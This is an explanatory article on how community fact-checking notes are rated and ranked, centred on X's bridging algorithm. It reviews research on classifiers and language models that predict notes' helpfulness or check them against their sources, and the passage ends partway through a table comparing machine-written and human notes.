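# Language models as raters of community fact-checking notes

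## What is a community note, and how do raters decide whether it is shown?

A community note is a short text that a volunteer proposes for a misleading social-media post, usually to correct a claim or add missing context. Other volunteers rate the note, and ordinary readers see it only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The best-known system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. It launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built their own versions. X selects which notes to show by applying a published algorithm to the volunteers' ratings, with no decision by professional fact-checkers or company staff.

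Those ratings are scarce and often slow to arrive, so researchers and X have built automated raters. These models score a note's helpfulness or predict how people will rate it.

### From request to display

Any X user with a verified phone number can request a community note from the menu on a post. Under X's 2024 guide page, *Request a Community Note*, each account started with five requests a day, and this limit rose or fell depending on how successful its requests were. According to *Request a Note* (2025), once a post has enough requests, an alert appears beneath it for "top writers", the contributors with the best record of Helpful notes. Top writers don't have to respond, and only 12% of the 98,685 requested posts in *Request a Note* received a note from one in response. Contributors can also write notes on any post they come across.

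To become a contributor, a user needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2026) reports that new contributors can only rate notes at first, and can write them once their "rating impact" reaches 5. This score rises when a rating matches the note's final status and falls when it does not. Volunteers therefore have some reason to predict what other raters will conclude, which is also the task of many automated raters.

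The writer of a note classifies the post as misleading or not misleading and gives the reason in the 280 characters X allows. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical case. A user complains that the campaign against homeopathy benefits only the drug companies, and welcomes a politician's promise to bring homeopathy back. The note's writer replies that there is next to no proof that homeopathic medicines work and that many countries do not recognise them, and links to Britain's National Health Service, an American government health centre, a journal article and Wikipedia. Mohammadi and colleagues found at least one link in 79.6% of English-language notes. Some writers instead argue that the post needs no correction, and often open their notes with "NNN", for "note not needed".

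Every new note starts with the status Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see it at this stage. X shows raters a selection of these notes. Its 2024 criteria favoured notes on recent posts that were likely to spread, notes by writers with a good record, and notes that the first raters had liked. Each rater grades the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick tags to give reasons, such as good sources, missing key points, or opinion in place of fact.

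The tags matter because raters can reject a note for reasons other than accuracy. A rater who thinks a post is a joke, or an opinion people are entitled to hold, can reject an accurate note on it. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers notes on posts that users had asked to have verified. Among the "not helpful" ratings on notes that called such a post misleading, 54.3% carried the tag "Note not needed" and 29.4% carried the tag "Incorrect".

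As ratings accumulate, the algorithm gives the note one of three statuses: Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. Only Helpful notes appear under the post for everyone. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, report that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful. The algorithm runs again as new ratings come in, so a displayed note can return to Needs More Ratings or become Not Helpful, and it then disappears from the post (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

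### From Birdwatch to Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Birdwatch began as a pilot for users in the United States. In its first 45 weeks, 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes on 10,321 posts, according to the Twitter team's own paper, *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). An early version used a supermajority rule, under which a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Outside researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse such a rule, and the team replaced it with the bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement across viewpoints. In October 2022 Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States. Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, had the feature renamed Community Notes in November, and it reached users abroad in December. Mohammadi and colleagues found that by January 2025 the public archive held 1.6 million notes from 227,702 contributors in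 103 languages.

YouTube was the first of the other large platforms to try the idea, with an American pilot in June 2024. Its version also differs most from the original, because invited users write the notes but outside evaluators rate them. These evaluators also assess YouTube's search results and recommendations. YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* said that contributors might later do the rating themselves. According to YouTube's help page *Write notes on videos*, the evaluators were still doing it in March 2026.

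Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in favour of notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, last updated in September 2026, a note may run to 500 characters and must include a link. Raters choose between two grades instead of three, and their ratings count only after they have submitted ten. The status of a published note locks after two weeks. The feature is fully live only in the United States, though Meta has begun tests in 16 Latin American countries. In *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*, Presser (2025) announced that nearly 80,000 American users had qualified as contributors and that TikTok would keep its global fact-checking programme alongside their notes.

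All three companies kept the central idea of X's system: a note needs support from people who have disagreed in the past.

### How the bridging algorithm works

Imagine a table with one row for every rater and one column for every note. Wojcik and colleagues put a 1 in a cell if the rater found the note helpful and a 0 if not; in the later scheme that the explainer *Community Notes by X* sets out, "somewhat helpful" counts as 0.5. Nearly all the cells are empty, since nobody rates more than a tiny part of the notes. The algorithm then searches for a small set of numbers that reproduces the filled cells as closely as possible. The technique is matrix factorisation, which is familiar from systems that recommend products or films. It predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

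predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The overall average reflects how readily raters in general approve of notes, and leniency reflects how much more generous or harsh one rater is than the rest. The viewpoint factors place raters and notes on a line. The algorithm infers this line from the ratings alone, without labels for who is on the left or the right, by giving similar numbers to people who tend to like and dislike the same notes. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor is added to the predicted rating, so the prediction goes up when the two factors have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs.

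A note's helpfulness score is the support left over after the other parts have accounted for as much as they can. Wojcik and colleagues used only this score, as a single verdict for all readers, whereas a film recommender would use the whole sum to guess what each viewer will enjoy. In their 2022 version, a note became Helpful at 0.40 or above, became Not Helpful at −0.08 or below, and otherwise stayed at Needs More Ratings.

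A small example shows why this differs from counting votes. Set the overall average at 0.2 and every rater's leniency at 0, and suppose that raters have viewpoint factors of either +1 or −1. A note receives 100 ratings. The 90 raters at +1 all find it helpful, and the 10 raters at −1 all reject it. Write *h* for its helpfulness score and *v* for its viewpoint factor. To match the ratings exactly, the numbers must satisfy

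0.2 + *h* + *v* = 1 for the supporters, and

0.2 + *h* − *v* = 0 for the opponents.

Adding the two equations gives 0.4 + 2*h* = 1, so *h* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.5. The note has 90% approval and would have passed the old 84% rule, but its score of 0.3 is below the threshold. If both groups like a note, the right-hand side of both equations is 1, so *v* is 0 and *h* is 0.8, and the note passes easily. In this simplified version, the size of each group doesn't affect the score. A note with 99 supporters and one opponent would have the same two equations as the first note and would also score 0.3.

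The real algorithm adds penalties to discourage large numbers. For each rating it adds up

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (average² + leniency² + helpfulness score²) + 0.03 × (rater's viewpoint² + note's viewpoint²)

and it looks for the values that make the total over all ratings as small as possible. A given amount of helpfulness costs five times as much as the same amount of viewpoint, so wherever viewpoint can account for a pattern of ratings, viewpoint gets most of the credit. This matters most when one side has not voted. Suppose that only the raters at +1 have seen a note and that all of them like it. Any *h* and *v* that add up to 0.8 fit the ratings perfectly, but the cheapest combination is an *h* of about 0.13 and a *v* of about 0.67. Unanimous applause from one camp therefore leaves a note far below the threshold until somebody from the other camp turns up.

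Wojcik and colleagues also ran the calculation twice. The first run used notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, and it produced provisional statuses. The team then removed raters whose early ratings matched those statuses less than 66% of the time, along with contributors whose own notes had done badly, and fitted the model again. In the pilot data, these filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. The filters were meant to keep careless or hostile raters from swaying the result, but raters who honestly and persistently disagree with the outcome also lose influence over it.

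In a December 2021 survey, the team showed Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw notes chosen by a supermajority vote were 22% less likely to agree with the post, and those who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely. Republicans found the matrix factorisation notes more helpful than the baselines by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the survey used only 38 notes and a larger survey the following April found an effect of 26% for the algorithm's choices. The direction of the advantage fits the algorithm's purpose, which was to find notes that more than one side would accept. In a separate experiment on the live platform, users who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

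X has revised the algorithm many times since 2022 but has kept its core. Miller and colleagues still describe a rater factor, learned from past ratings, that represents a contributor's viewpoint. The algorithm also has weaknesses, including sensitivity to small numbers of biased raters.

### Late verdicts and missing verdicts

Raters with opposing views often take a long time to agree. Wu and colleagues followed 30,791 English-language notes on health, attached to 25,484 posts, up to August 2025. The median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the median time from that note to a first status was another 7.2 hours. Their headline delay of 17.6 hours is the sum of these two medians, which need not equal the median of the whole wait. In the slowest tenth of cases, the wait from first note to first status lasted more than 76 hours.

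Figures for the platform as a whole are similar, allowing for the different points at which researchers start the clock. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 6.2 hours from the writing of a note to its Helpful status. The mean is higher, at 21.7 hours, because a minority of notes wait for days. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours from the publication of a post to the display of its note, compared with an average repost half-life of 6.25 hours, the time in which a post collects half of its reposts. This suggests that faster writing alone would not solve the problem. Even if a note were ready the moment a post appeared, about half of the reposts would still happen during a typical six-hour wait for the raters.

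Most notes never receive a verdict. In the health data, 87.9% stayed at Needs More Ratings. Mohammadi and colleagues found almost the same share, 87.7%, among all notes written up to January 2025, and only 8.3% became Helpful. Not all of these notes deserved to appear, since several may compete for one post and some only say that no note is needed. Counting posts instead of notes is fairer, and 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note had a Helpful one at some point.

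The share of notes rated Helpful differs by language. *Community Notes* (2025) reports an average of 10.9% across languages with more than 1,000 notes, but only 5.83% for Polish and 6.86% for Dutch. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports a broad decline in the Helpful share from May 2024 onwards.

A lack of ratings, the cause Wu and colleagues give for the missing verdicts, accounts for only about half of them. Using data from June 2026, Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes at Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten ratings, the practical minimum for Helpful. The other 46% had ten or more but still lacked the necessary agreement. In an extreme case, Donald Trump's August 2023 post with his police mugshot attracted 90 notes, more than any other post in Mohammadi and colleagues' data, and none of them became Helpful.

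This distinction affects what automation could achieve. When a sound note has gone unseen, a model that predicts the missing ratings might deliver the verdict people would have reached anyway, only sooner. But if dozens of people have rated a note and remain divided, a model that issued a verdict would be overruling them.

The number of notes is growing faster than the number of people willing to rate them. Arora and colleagues compared the second half of 2025 with the first half of 2026, when AI note writers (automated accounts that propose notes) were active on X. The number of submitted notes rose by 59% while the total number of ratings barely changed, so the number of ratings per note fell by 35%.

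### Classifiers, language models and fine-tuning

The simplest automated rater is a classifier, a program that sorts items into fixed classes, here Helpful and Not Helpful. Developers give it many past notes with the statuses they received, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those statuses as closely as possible. For a new note, the classifier typically returns a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the note counts as Helpful. Community Notes suits this method because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the algorithm's code, so every note with a verdict can serve as a training example.

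A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. With further training, it can follow instructions and answer questions on almost any subject. It can rate a note without any past ratings. A developer gives it the post, the proposed note and a list of criteria, and asks for a grade. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

Fine-tuning lies between the two. The developer continues training an existing language model on a smaller set of examples from the task at hand. Miller and colleagues describe two fine-tuned models of very different sizes. The smaller, ClaimOpinion, is a version of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The team trained it on past rating tags and statuses to predict whether raters will see a note as answering the claims in a post without adding opinion. For a second check, the team fine-tuned Grok,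 the large language model behind X's chatbot, on Community Notes data to predict whether a particular note will become Helpful on a particular post. Unlike ClaimOpinion, this version of Grok can search the web and look up other posts on X before it answers.

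## How accurately can a model predict the crowd's verdict from a note's text?

The simplest automated rater receives a post and a proposed note and returns Helpful or Not Helpful, sometimes with reasons. It has no information about the people who will vote, and it can predict their verdict only because they respond in fairly regular ways to a note's content and wording.

Suppose someone posts, "The council has banned gas stoves. Your kitchen is next." One contributor proposes the note "The rule covers only buildings approved after January 2027. Existing homes can keep and replace gas stoves", and links to the council's published text. Another proposes "Typical scaremongering. Nobody wants your stove", without a link. Most people would guess that the crowd is more likely to approve the linked note, and a model can learn to guess the same way.

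### Training an encoder or prompting a language model

A text encoder, such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, is a language model that turns a passage into numbers instead of continuing it. The developer joins the post and the note into one string, with a marker between them. The program splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer adjusts each token's numbers based on the other tokens, so "existing homes" in the note can affect the numbers for "your kitchen" in the post. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the note is Helpful.

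Before fine-tuning, the model's probabilities are useless for predicting the crowd's verdicts. Fine-tuning on thousands of past notes brings them closer to those verdicts. X's team made ClaimOpinion the same way.

A prompted large language model skips this step. It applies whatever general idea of helpfulness it learned from its training text, whereas the encoder learns the habits of Community Notes raters, including habits that nobody has written down.

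Developers can also fine-tune the large model itself, often with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

### The COMMUNITYNOTES dataset

In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2026) report the largest published comparison of these methods on X's notes. They collected X's public data from January 2021 to December 2024 and reran the official ranking algorithm to obtain each note's status. They discarded every note whose status was Needs More Ratings, which left 104,966 posts with their notes, 58,569 in English and 46,397 in other languages. Japanese and Spanish were the most common languages after English, each with about a tenth of the notes. Nearly 85% of the posts had just one note. All the notes were Helpful on 64% of the posts and Not Helpful on 31%, while 4% of the posts had some of each.

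Xing and colleagues had models predict a note's verdict together with the reasons for it. The reasons come from the tags that raters tick. When X's algorithm decides a note's status, it also attaches the two tags that best explain the decision, and if it cannot find two, the note goes back to Needs More Ratings. Xing and colleagues merged a pair of duplicate tags and dropped the uninformative "other", which left eight reasons for a Helpful verdict and ten for a Not Helpful one.

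The researchers used 70% of the posts for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test. On English notes, they fine-tuned eight encoders and used LoRA to fine-tune two large language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They also tested the two large models with a prompt alone. The scores are F1 values, which combine precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

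| Model, tested on English notes | F1 for verdict | F1 for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompt only | 0.636 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.1, prompt with first definitions | 0.783 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1, prompt with optimised definitions | 0.785 | 0.344 |
| Mistral, prompt only | 0.761 | 0.135 |
| Mistral, prompt with first definitions | 0.776 | 0.257 |
| Mistral, prompt with optimised definitions | 0.786 | 0.324 |
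| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.866 | 0.631 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.896 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 0.919 | 0.640 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.920 | 0.620 |

Fine-tuning matters far more than model size. A fine-tuned BERT-base, a small model from 2018, beat both of the much larger models when they were only prompted. After fine-tuning, the larger models beat BERT-base by about five points on the verdict. Results were similar in other languages, where Llama 3.1 had the best verdict score, 0.928.

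The prompted scores may be weaker than they look, depending on how F1 was calculated. Xing and colleagues label the measure only "F1", which could mean the score on the Helpful class or an average over both classes. About two-thirds of the notes are Helpful, so a program that always answered "Helpful" would have an F1 of about 0.80 on the Helpful class, slightly above the best prompted result of 0.786. If the published figures are averages over both classes, that program would score only about 0.40, and 0.786 is respectable. The fine-tuned models beat that program on either measure, but how useful they would be on the live platform also depends on the base rate and on the notes without a verdict.

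Reasons were much harder to predict than verdicts. The large models had to name exactly two reasons for each note, and Llama's score of 0.640 means that it got about 1.3 of the two right on average. DeBERTa-large could name any number of reasons, and its precision of 0.589 and recall of 0.759 imply that it named about 2.6 per note. The encoders' small lead on reasons may be partly due to this difference.

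Scores also varied widely between reasons. DeBERTa-large scored 0.794 on "addresses the claim", which applied to 6,630 test notes, 0.658 on "argumentative or biased", and 0.096 on "irrelevant sources", which applied to only 84. Rarity explains some of this variation, since the model had few examples of the rare reasons to learn from, but it also scored only 0.345 on "incorrect", which applied to 780 notes. An encoder can detect an argumentative tone from a note's wording, but detecting a false statement requires facts that its input doesn't contain.

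### Writing down what the reasons mean

X gives raters the names of the tags but no clear definitions, as Xing and colleagues point out. One rater may tick "clear" and another "important context" for the same quality, and DeBERTa-large regularly confused these tags with each other and with "addresses the claim". A prompted model is at a greater disadvantage because it has only the tag names.

Xing and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write the missing definitions. For each reason, they gave it 40 random examples of posts and notes tagged with that reason and asked what the examples had in common. Some of these first definitions were poor. For example, the one for "empathetic" mostly describes correcting misleading claims accurately and barely mentions empathy.

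They then improved the definitions with PromptAgent, a program that searches for better instructions using Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing software. Each version of the instructions is a point on a branching tree. One model comments on the mistakes a version leads to, and another rewrites the version in response, creating new branches. The program estimates how well each branch is likely to do, explores the promising ones further, and keeps the best path it finds. The optimised definition of "empathetic" does mention respect and the reader's trust. The optimised instructions also rank the reasons, putting a direct correction of the post's main claim first and counting "good sources" only where the sourcing is itself decisive.

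The definitions helped the prompted models a lot, but unevenly. Llama's verdict score rose by 15 points with the first definitions, and Mistral's by less than two. On reasons, the optimised definitions closed about two-fifths of the gap between the plain prompt and the fine-tuned version of the same model. Optimising the definitions added four to seven points on reasons and at most one on verdicts, so most of the benefit came from having definitions at all.

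Xing and colleagues also added the optimised definitions to the encoders, through an extra layer that lets the encoder use the definitions most relevant to each note. This raised the reason scores by one or two points and the verdict scores by about one point or less. Presumably, the encoders had already learned most of the definitions' content from tens of thousands of examples.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, found the same pattern outside fact-checking. They took 46 English test sets from published papers and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed-choice questions without training. Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of them. On 18 of the other 34, they traced the shortfall mainly to a convention that the human labellers followed but the label's name did not state. Rewritten questions, chosen using 500 labelled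 examples, closed a median of 72% of the gap, while LoRA fine-tuning of an open language model on the same examples closed 97%.

The volunteers who rated the notes never saw the definitions obtained in this way. GPT-4o and PromptAgent inferred them from tags the volunteers had already ticked, so the definitions describe a pattern in past choices, which may differ from the standard the volunteers had in mind. The optimised instructions also forbid assigning a "helpful" reason to any note with a serious factual error, and a model that sees only the post and the note has to detect such errors from memory.

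### Using helpfulness scores in other fact-checking systems

If a model has learned what makes an explanation useful, its scores might help a program that checks claims directly. Xing and colleagues tested this on CLIMATE-FEVER, a collection of real claims about climate change, each with several sentences of evidence. Their encoders, trained on Community Notes, labelled every evidence sentence as helpful or unhelpful and gave reasons. Llama 3.1 then judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was in dispute. It received only the claim and the evidence in one condition, and in the other it also received the helpfulness labels and an instruction to give less weight to unhelpful sentences.

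Labels from the two ModernBERT encoders raised the score from about 0.52 to 0.535, a small but statistically significant improvement. Labels from RoBERTa and DeBERTa added between 0.001 and 0.004. These smaller gains may be noise, because the runs without any labels varied between 0.517 and 0.521 even though they were in principle all the same test.

A related test asked the encoders to recognise when a piece of evidence leaves out something necessary to judge a claim. The best of those trained only on Community Notes, ModernBERT-large, reached an F1 of 0.808, against 0.904 for the same encoder after training on the task itself. RoBERTa-base scored 0.612 against 0.894. The reason label that the encoders output most often was "missing key points", which is close to what the task tests. Some of what the encoders learned from notes carried over to other kinds of evidence, but how much depended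 heavily on the encoder. DeBERTa-large, the best encoder on the notes, was among those that gained least on the climate claims, and Xing and colleagues suspect that some encoders overfitted the notes.

### Leakage, and tests on new notes

A model's test score can overstate its accuracy if its training data contained information about the answers. Researchers call this leakage or contamination, and it can happen in two ways. A language model's original training text may include the test notes themselves, or news stories about the same hoaxes. The training and test portions of a dataset may also cover the same claims. If the gas-stove rumour appeared in 50 posts, a random split would put some in each portion, and a model could score well by memorising the rumour.

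*COMMUNITYNOTES* is better protected against prior exposure to the notes than against rumours that recur across the training and test posts. Llama 3.1 and the version of Mistral in the test date from 2024, so their pretraining data may have included some of the notes. But BERT and RoBERTa came out before Birdwatch existed, so prior exposure cannot explain their scores of between 0.866 and 0.890 after fine-tuning. Repeated rumours might partly explain those scores, since Xing and colleagues describe no cut-off date between the training posts and the test posts. The scores therefore show how well a model judges more notes from the same period, and it might do worse on later news.

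Franzmeyer, Shtedritski and colleagues (2024), in *HelloFresh*, had designed a benchmark around this problem two years earlier. They used about 3,000 notes from October 2023 to January 2024, all written after the tested models' training data ended, and planned to release a new batch every quarter. The notes were split evenly between Helpful and Not Helpful, and all were in English and on posts without pictures or video. Five models, including GPT-4, had to answer "yes" if the post was misleading and the note gave helpful context, and "no" otherwise.

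Franzmeyer and colleagues wrote one prompt, had four of the models rephrase it, and found that results differed considerably across the five versions. To imitate a real deployment, they chose the prompt with the highest precision on the October and November notes and applied it to those from December and January. The best model, GPT-4, reached a precision of 75%, meaning that the crowd had rated three out of four of the notes it passed as helpful. Guessing would have given 50%. They counted a model as usable if it found at least a fifth of the Helpful notes, so GPT-4 could still have missed many of them.

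Web access usually helped. In this version, the model wrote a search query, summarised the first five pages it could read, and answered the same question using the summaries. The search excluded results from X so that the model could not find the note's verdict there.

All the models had F1 scores about 30% lower on the quarter of notes with the fewest votes, between 5 and 36. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the crowd's verdict is itself less reliable when few people have voted. If so, some of the models' errors are due to noise in the verdicts. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for automation, because predictions would save the most time on notes with few ratings.

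Later results are broadly similar. Wu and colleagues tested prompted models on 1,000 health notes, 800 of them Helpful, and GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 74%. HealthJudge, a language model they fine-tuned on about 2,700 similar notes, did better. They removed the links from the notes first, so these scores reflect only the explanation. *VASTU* (2026) also found that prompted models did worse than trained ones on a related task, recognising which comments an online community values. GPT-4o ranked a valued comment above another one 60% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with 74% for a fine-tuned encoder and 65% for simple logistic regression.

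Most of these figures come from models that are one or two generations old. Current models are much more capable in general, but that does not necessarily close the gap. In *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), models scored notes on the Chinese platform Weibo. GPT-6 Astra's scores differed from the human scores by 1.10 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.75 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

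### What the text reveals and what it leaves out

Any of these models could detect the differences between the two notes about gas stoves. One answers the post's claim in a neutral tone and gives a source, while the other insults the author and offers no evidence. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, studied 41,128 notes and found that the odds of human raters judging a note helpful were 2.70 times higher if it had a link. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Links to highly partisan sites, left or right, made notes less helpful than links to more neutral ones, so a model could also use the choice of source to predict the verdict.

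Such clues can go out of date. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that human-written notes with more citations received better ratings, but that the number of citations made almost no difference for notes written by language models. The *COMMUNITYNOTES* data end in December 2024, nine months before X opened its interface to AI note writers. An encoder that learned from those data to give higher scores to notes with more citations might therefore overrate machine-written notes, because language models can add links easily.

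The text also leaves out any media in the post. If the stove post included a photograph of an official letter, a text-only rater would not see what readers were reacting to. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that more than half of proposed notes belong to posts with media. The text doesn't show how many people will see the post, either. If only a few hundred do, the linked note may never get the ten or so ratings it needs, however good it is. Miller and colleagues account for this with a separate model that uses views, likes and reposts to predict whether a post is likely to get a Helpful note at all.

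Above all, the text does not show who will rate the note. The bridging algorithm will pass the linked note if raters on both sides of the usual divide see it and like it, but the note stays hidden if only people who favour the council's rule rate it, however much they like it. A model given only the text must make the same prediction in both cases.

The crowd's verdict can also change. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 13,202 of 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024, or 30.2%, later lost their Helpful status. A model trained on one month's verdicts would have learned some verdicts that had changed by the next month.

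The crowd's verdict is easy to reproduce once the ratings are in. In a replay of real Community Notes decisions, *Deliberative Curation* (2026) found that a simple majority of the raters agreed with the official outcome 99.1% of the time. The bridging algorithm still matters, because notes that split the two camps tend to stay at Needs More Ratings without reaching a settled verdict. But the result suggests that much of a text-only rater's error depends on the votes and would not be corrected by a closer reading of the note.

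## Can a model check that a note is correct as well as appealing?

A model trained to predict raters' verdicts learns their mistakes as well as their good judgement. Suppose a third contributor answers the gas-stove post with "The rule covers only buildings approved after January 2026. Existing homes can keep and replace gas stoves", and links to the council's text, which gives the year as 2027. The wording is as calm and direct as in the correct note. Raters who don't open the link will probably approve it, and a classifier trained on their verdicts will approve notes like it. To catch the error, a person or a program has to check the note against the source.

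Predicting whether raters will like a note is a different task from judging whether it is relevant, true to its sources and useful. Wu and colleagues built CrowdNotes+, a system that writes health notes and is also meant to judge them by these three criteria.

### Relevance, then correctness, then helpfulness

To grade a note, CrowdNotes+ opens each link in the note and splits the page into overlapping passages of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. For each link, it keeps only the passage closest in meaning to the post.

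The relevance test comes first, and a note that fails any test does not go on to the next. In the relevance test, GPT-4.1 receives the post and the passages, but not the note, and decides whether at least one passage helps a reader assess the post's claim. In the correctness test, GPT-4.1 receives the note and the passages, but not the post, and fails the note if it distorts any source. In the helpfulness test, HealthJudge receives the post and the note's text without its links, and answers yes or no using criteria based on X's rating tags.

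The correctness test is meant to catch errors such as a note misreporting the study it cites. In one case, a post repeated a doctor's claim that Covid vaccines had caused a spike in cancer. The human note replied that cancer rates had fallen since the pandemic began, but the study it cited had found a 7.3% fall in cancer diagnoses while the pandemic was disrupting health care. Using the same study, GPT-4.1 also rejected the doctor's claim, but wrote that diagnoses had fallen temporarily, probably because fewer people could get care.

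A note counts as correct here if it agrees with the passages, even if the passages are false. HealthJudge, which tests helpfulness, is a version of the small medical model Lingshu-7B fine-tuned on the crowd's verdicts, so it is another predictor of what raters will like. Anything CrowdNotes+ adds to the crowd's judgement must therefore come from the relevance and correctness tests.

The share of notes that pass everything is a product:

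P(relevant) × P(correct, if relevant) × P(helpful, if relevant and correct)

For human notes that the crowd had rated Helpful, the combined pass rate is 0.893 × 0.843 × 0.973, or 73.2%. A note has to pass all three tests, so their order doesn't affect which notes survive, only which test a rejection is attributed to.

### HealthNotes and the accuracy of the judges

Wu and colleagues tested the system on HealthNotes, a set of 1,268 human-written notes from May 2022 to August 2025. Half had the status Helpful and half Not Helpful, although about 80% of the health notes with a verdict were Helpful.

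Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, HealthJudge and four other judges on a separate set of 1,000 notes. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 74%, and HealthJudge scored higher. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and a program that always answered "Helpful" would score about 44%.

| Judge | Macro-F1 against the crowd's verdict |
|---|---|
| HealthJudge | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.1% |
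| GPT-4.1 | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.4% |
| Lingshu-32B | 64.7% |
| Lingshu-7B, before fine-tuning | 51.7% |

Fine-tuning took one model from nearly useless as a judge to the best of the six, but these scores measure only agreement with the crowd. The crowd doesn't judge relevance or correctness separately, so three graduate students checked GPT-4.1's decisions on those. A majority of the students accepted all 100 relevance decisions they saw and 97 of the 100 correctness decisions (Wu and colleagues' preprint gives 99). The students saw each decision with the model's reasoning and judged whether it was reliable. People find it easier to accept a plausible explanation than to reach the same answer alone, and Wu and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check.

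HealthJudge's results on HealthNotes also have a problem, because some of the notes it was tested on were in its training data. Wu and colleagues state that the two sets are distinct, but by their own counts only 742 health notes had a Not Helpful verdict. HealthNotes contains 634 of them and HealthJudge trained on 542, so at least 434 must be in both. HealthJudge may therefore have rejected many of these notes because it had already learned their labels. The 1,000-note comparison in the table does not have this problem.

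### When the evidence is at fault

A model that judges a note only against its cited evidence will miss errors in that evidence. If the gas-stove note with the wrong year had cited a local blog that made the same mistake, it would have passed both of GPT-4.1's tests, because the blog is relevant and the note repeats it faithfully. HealthJudge would then have received a clear, neutral text with no link. None of the three tests measures whether a source is trustworthy.

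A model can also mistake an accurate note for an inaccurate one. The council's text might run to forty pages, with the ban on page 2 and the exemption for existing homes on page 30. The passage closest to "The council has banned gas stoves" is probably the one on page 2. If the model checks the accurate note against only that passage, the exemption will appear to be made up.

Models also choose weak sources when they run their own searches. One post misrepresented a journal article as linking vaccines to excess deaths. The human writer cited the article itself, while a model running in CrowdNotes+ cited a press release about it. The relevance test could easily accept either source.

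### Do raters mistake fluency for accuracy?

Wu and colleagues claim that raters often reward fluent style over factual rigour. Their evidence comes from the 634 HealthNotes notes that the crowd had rated Helpful. Going by their percentages, 68 of these failed the relevance test, another 89 failed on correctness, and HealthJudge rejected 13 more. Two experts reviewed the 89 together and sorted the faults into claims that the source did not support, misread sources, and conclusions broader than the evidence.

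This is reasonable evidence that raters approve some notes without checking the sources closely. It isn't evidence about fluency, because Wu and colleagues didn't measure style. To support a claim about fluency, they would have to show that raters approve smoother notes more often than clumsy ones with the same facts, for instance by asking them to grade two versions of each note.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. Some of the 89 notes may have relied on a part of the cited page that the system discarded. GPT-4.1 may also have misread some pages, but an error rate of 3% would account for fewer than 20 of the 89. Raters may also know that a note is true and approve it despite a poor link. In one case, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The crowd approved a note that cited a page from the association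 about heart disease in general, and the relevance test rejected it because the page did not mention vaccines. But a writer who wants to refute an invented quotation has little to cite, because there is no original statement to link to.

Only 44% of the notes that the crowd rejected passed both the relevance and the correctness tests, compared with 75% of the notes it approved. This also counts against a strong version of the claim, since raters' verdicts do follow the quality of the evidence to some extent.

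### Machine-written notes against human ones

Wu and colleagues had 15 models write notes for the HealthNotes posts and graded them with the same three tests. The models used the human writer's sources in one condition and sources from a web search in the other. Six models, including OpenAI's o3, did the searching, and the rest wrote from what one of these six had found. Each searching model wrote several different queries, pooled the results, and repeatedly picked the most useful remaining result until it had as many sources as the human writer. It could use only pages available when the human wrote the note.

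The table gives the share of notes that passed all three tests, for the human writers and five of the models.

| Writer | Crowd approved the human note: same sources | Crowd approved the human note: web search | Crowd rejected the human note: same sources | Crowd rejected the human note: web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.2% | – | 5.5% | – |
| o3 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 40.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 88.5% | 40.2% | 69.9% |
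| MedGemma-27B | 79.0% | 79.8% | 30.9% | 58.7% |
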